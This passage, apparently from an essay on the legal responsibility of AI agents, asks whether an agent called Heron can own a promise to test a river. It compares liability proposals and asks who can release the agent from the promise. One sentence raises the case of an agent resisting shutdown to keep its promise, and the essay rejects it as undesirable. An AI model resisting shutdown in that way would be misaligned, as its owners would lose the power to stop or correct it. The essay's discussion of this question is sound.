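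| Proposal | Who owes the tests | What the council could seize |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | Heron, if a legislature gives it that duty | Heron's own funds or software |
| Arbel and colleagues | An A-corp that Heron runs and people own | The A-corp's property, and sometimes the owners' |
| Brensing | An operating company through which Heron acts | Its property, with the holding company behind it |
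| Gervais and Nay | Whoever put Heron to work | That person's or company's property |
| Chesterman | The people or companies behind Heron | Their property, including money set aside for harm |

### Penalties on the owner

In most of these schemes, people would bear much of the cost of Heron's broken promise, but that alone doesn't show that the commitment isn't Heron's. When a court fines the paper company, its shareholders end up poorer, but the broken promise was still the company's.

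It matters more whether the loss affects what Heron can do. Suppose Heron runs an A-corp with $120,000 in the bank and needs the money for its driver and its servers. A penalty would make the owner's investment worth less, but it would also leave Heron less able to pursue its goals, so Heron has something to lose by breaking its word. If the owner refills the account after every fine, Heron loses nothing, and only the owner has a reason to make sure the tests go ahead. The owner could do that by retraining or replacing Heron, but then the strategic commitment is the owner's.

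The other question is who can release Heron from the promise. Southmill's pledge was more than a plan because its rules left that power with the town. If Heron's owner can tell it to stop testing, its word is no more reliable than the owner's. But people have good reasons to keep such power over AI systems. Brensing wants to be able to reverse the arrangement. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that no AI system should manage a business unless the law can hold it to a manager's duties, and that owners should keep the power to remove it. Few people would want an agent to keep its promise by resisting shutdown so that it could go on testing the river.

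The council can get its tests without giving Heron that much independence. If an operating company owes the tests, the owner can shut Heron down at any time, and the company must then find another agent or a human chemist to do the work. But then the promise belongs to the company. Heron would be in the position of a Merck chief executive, who may keep the company's promise for years but doesn't take it with him when he leaves.
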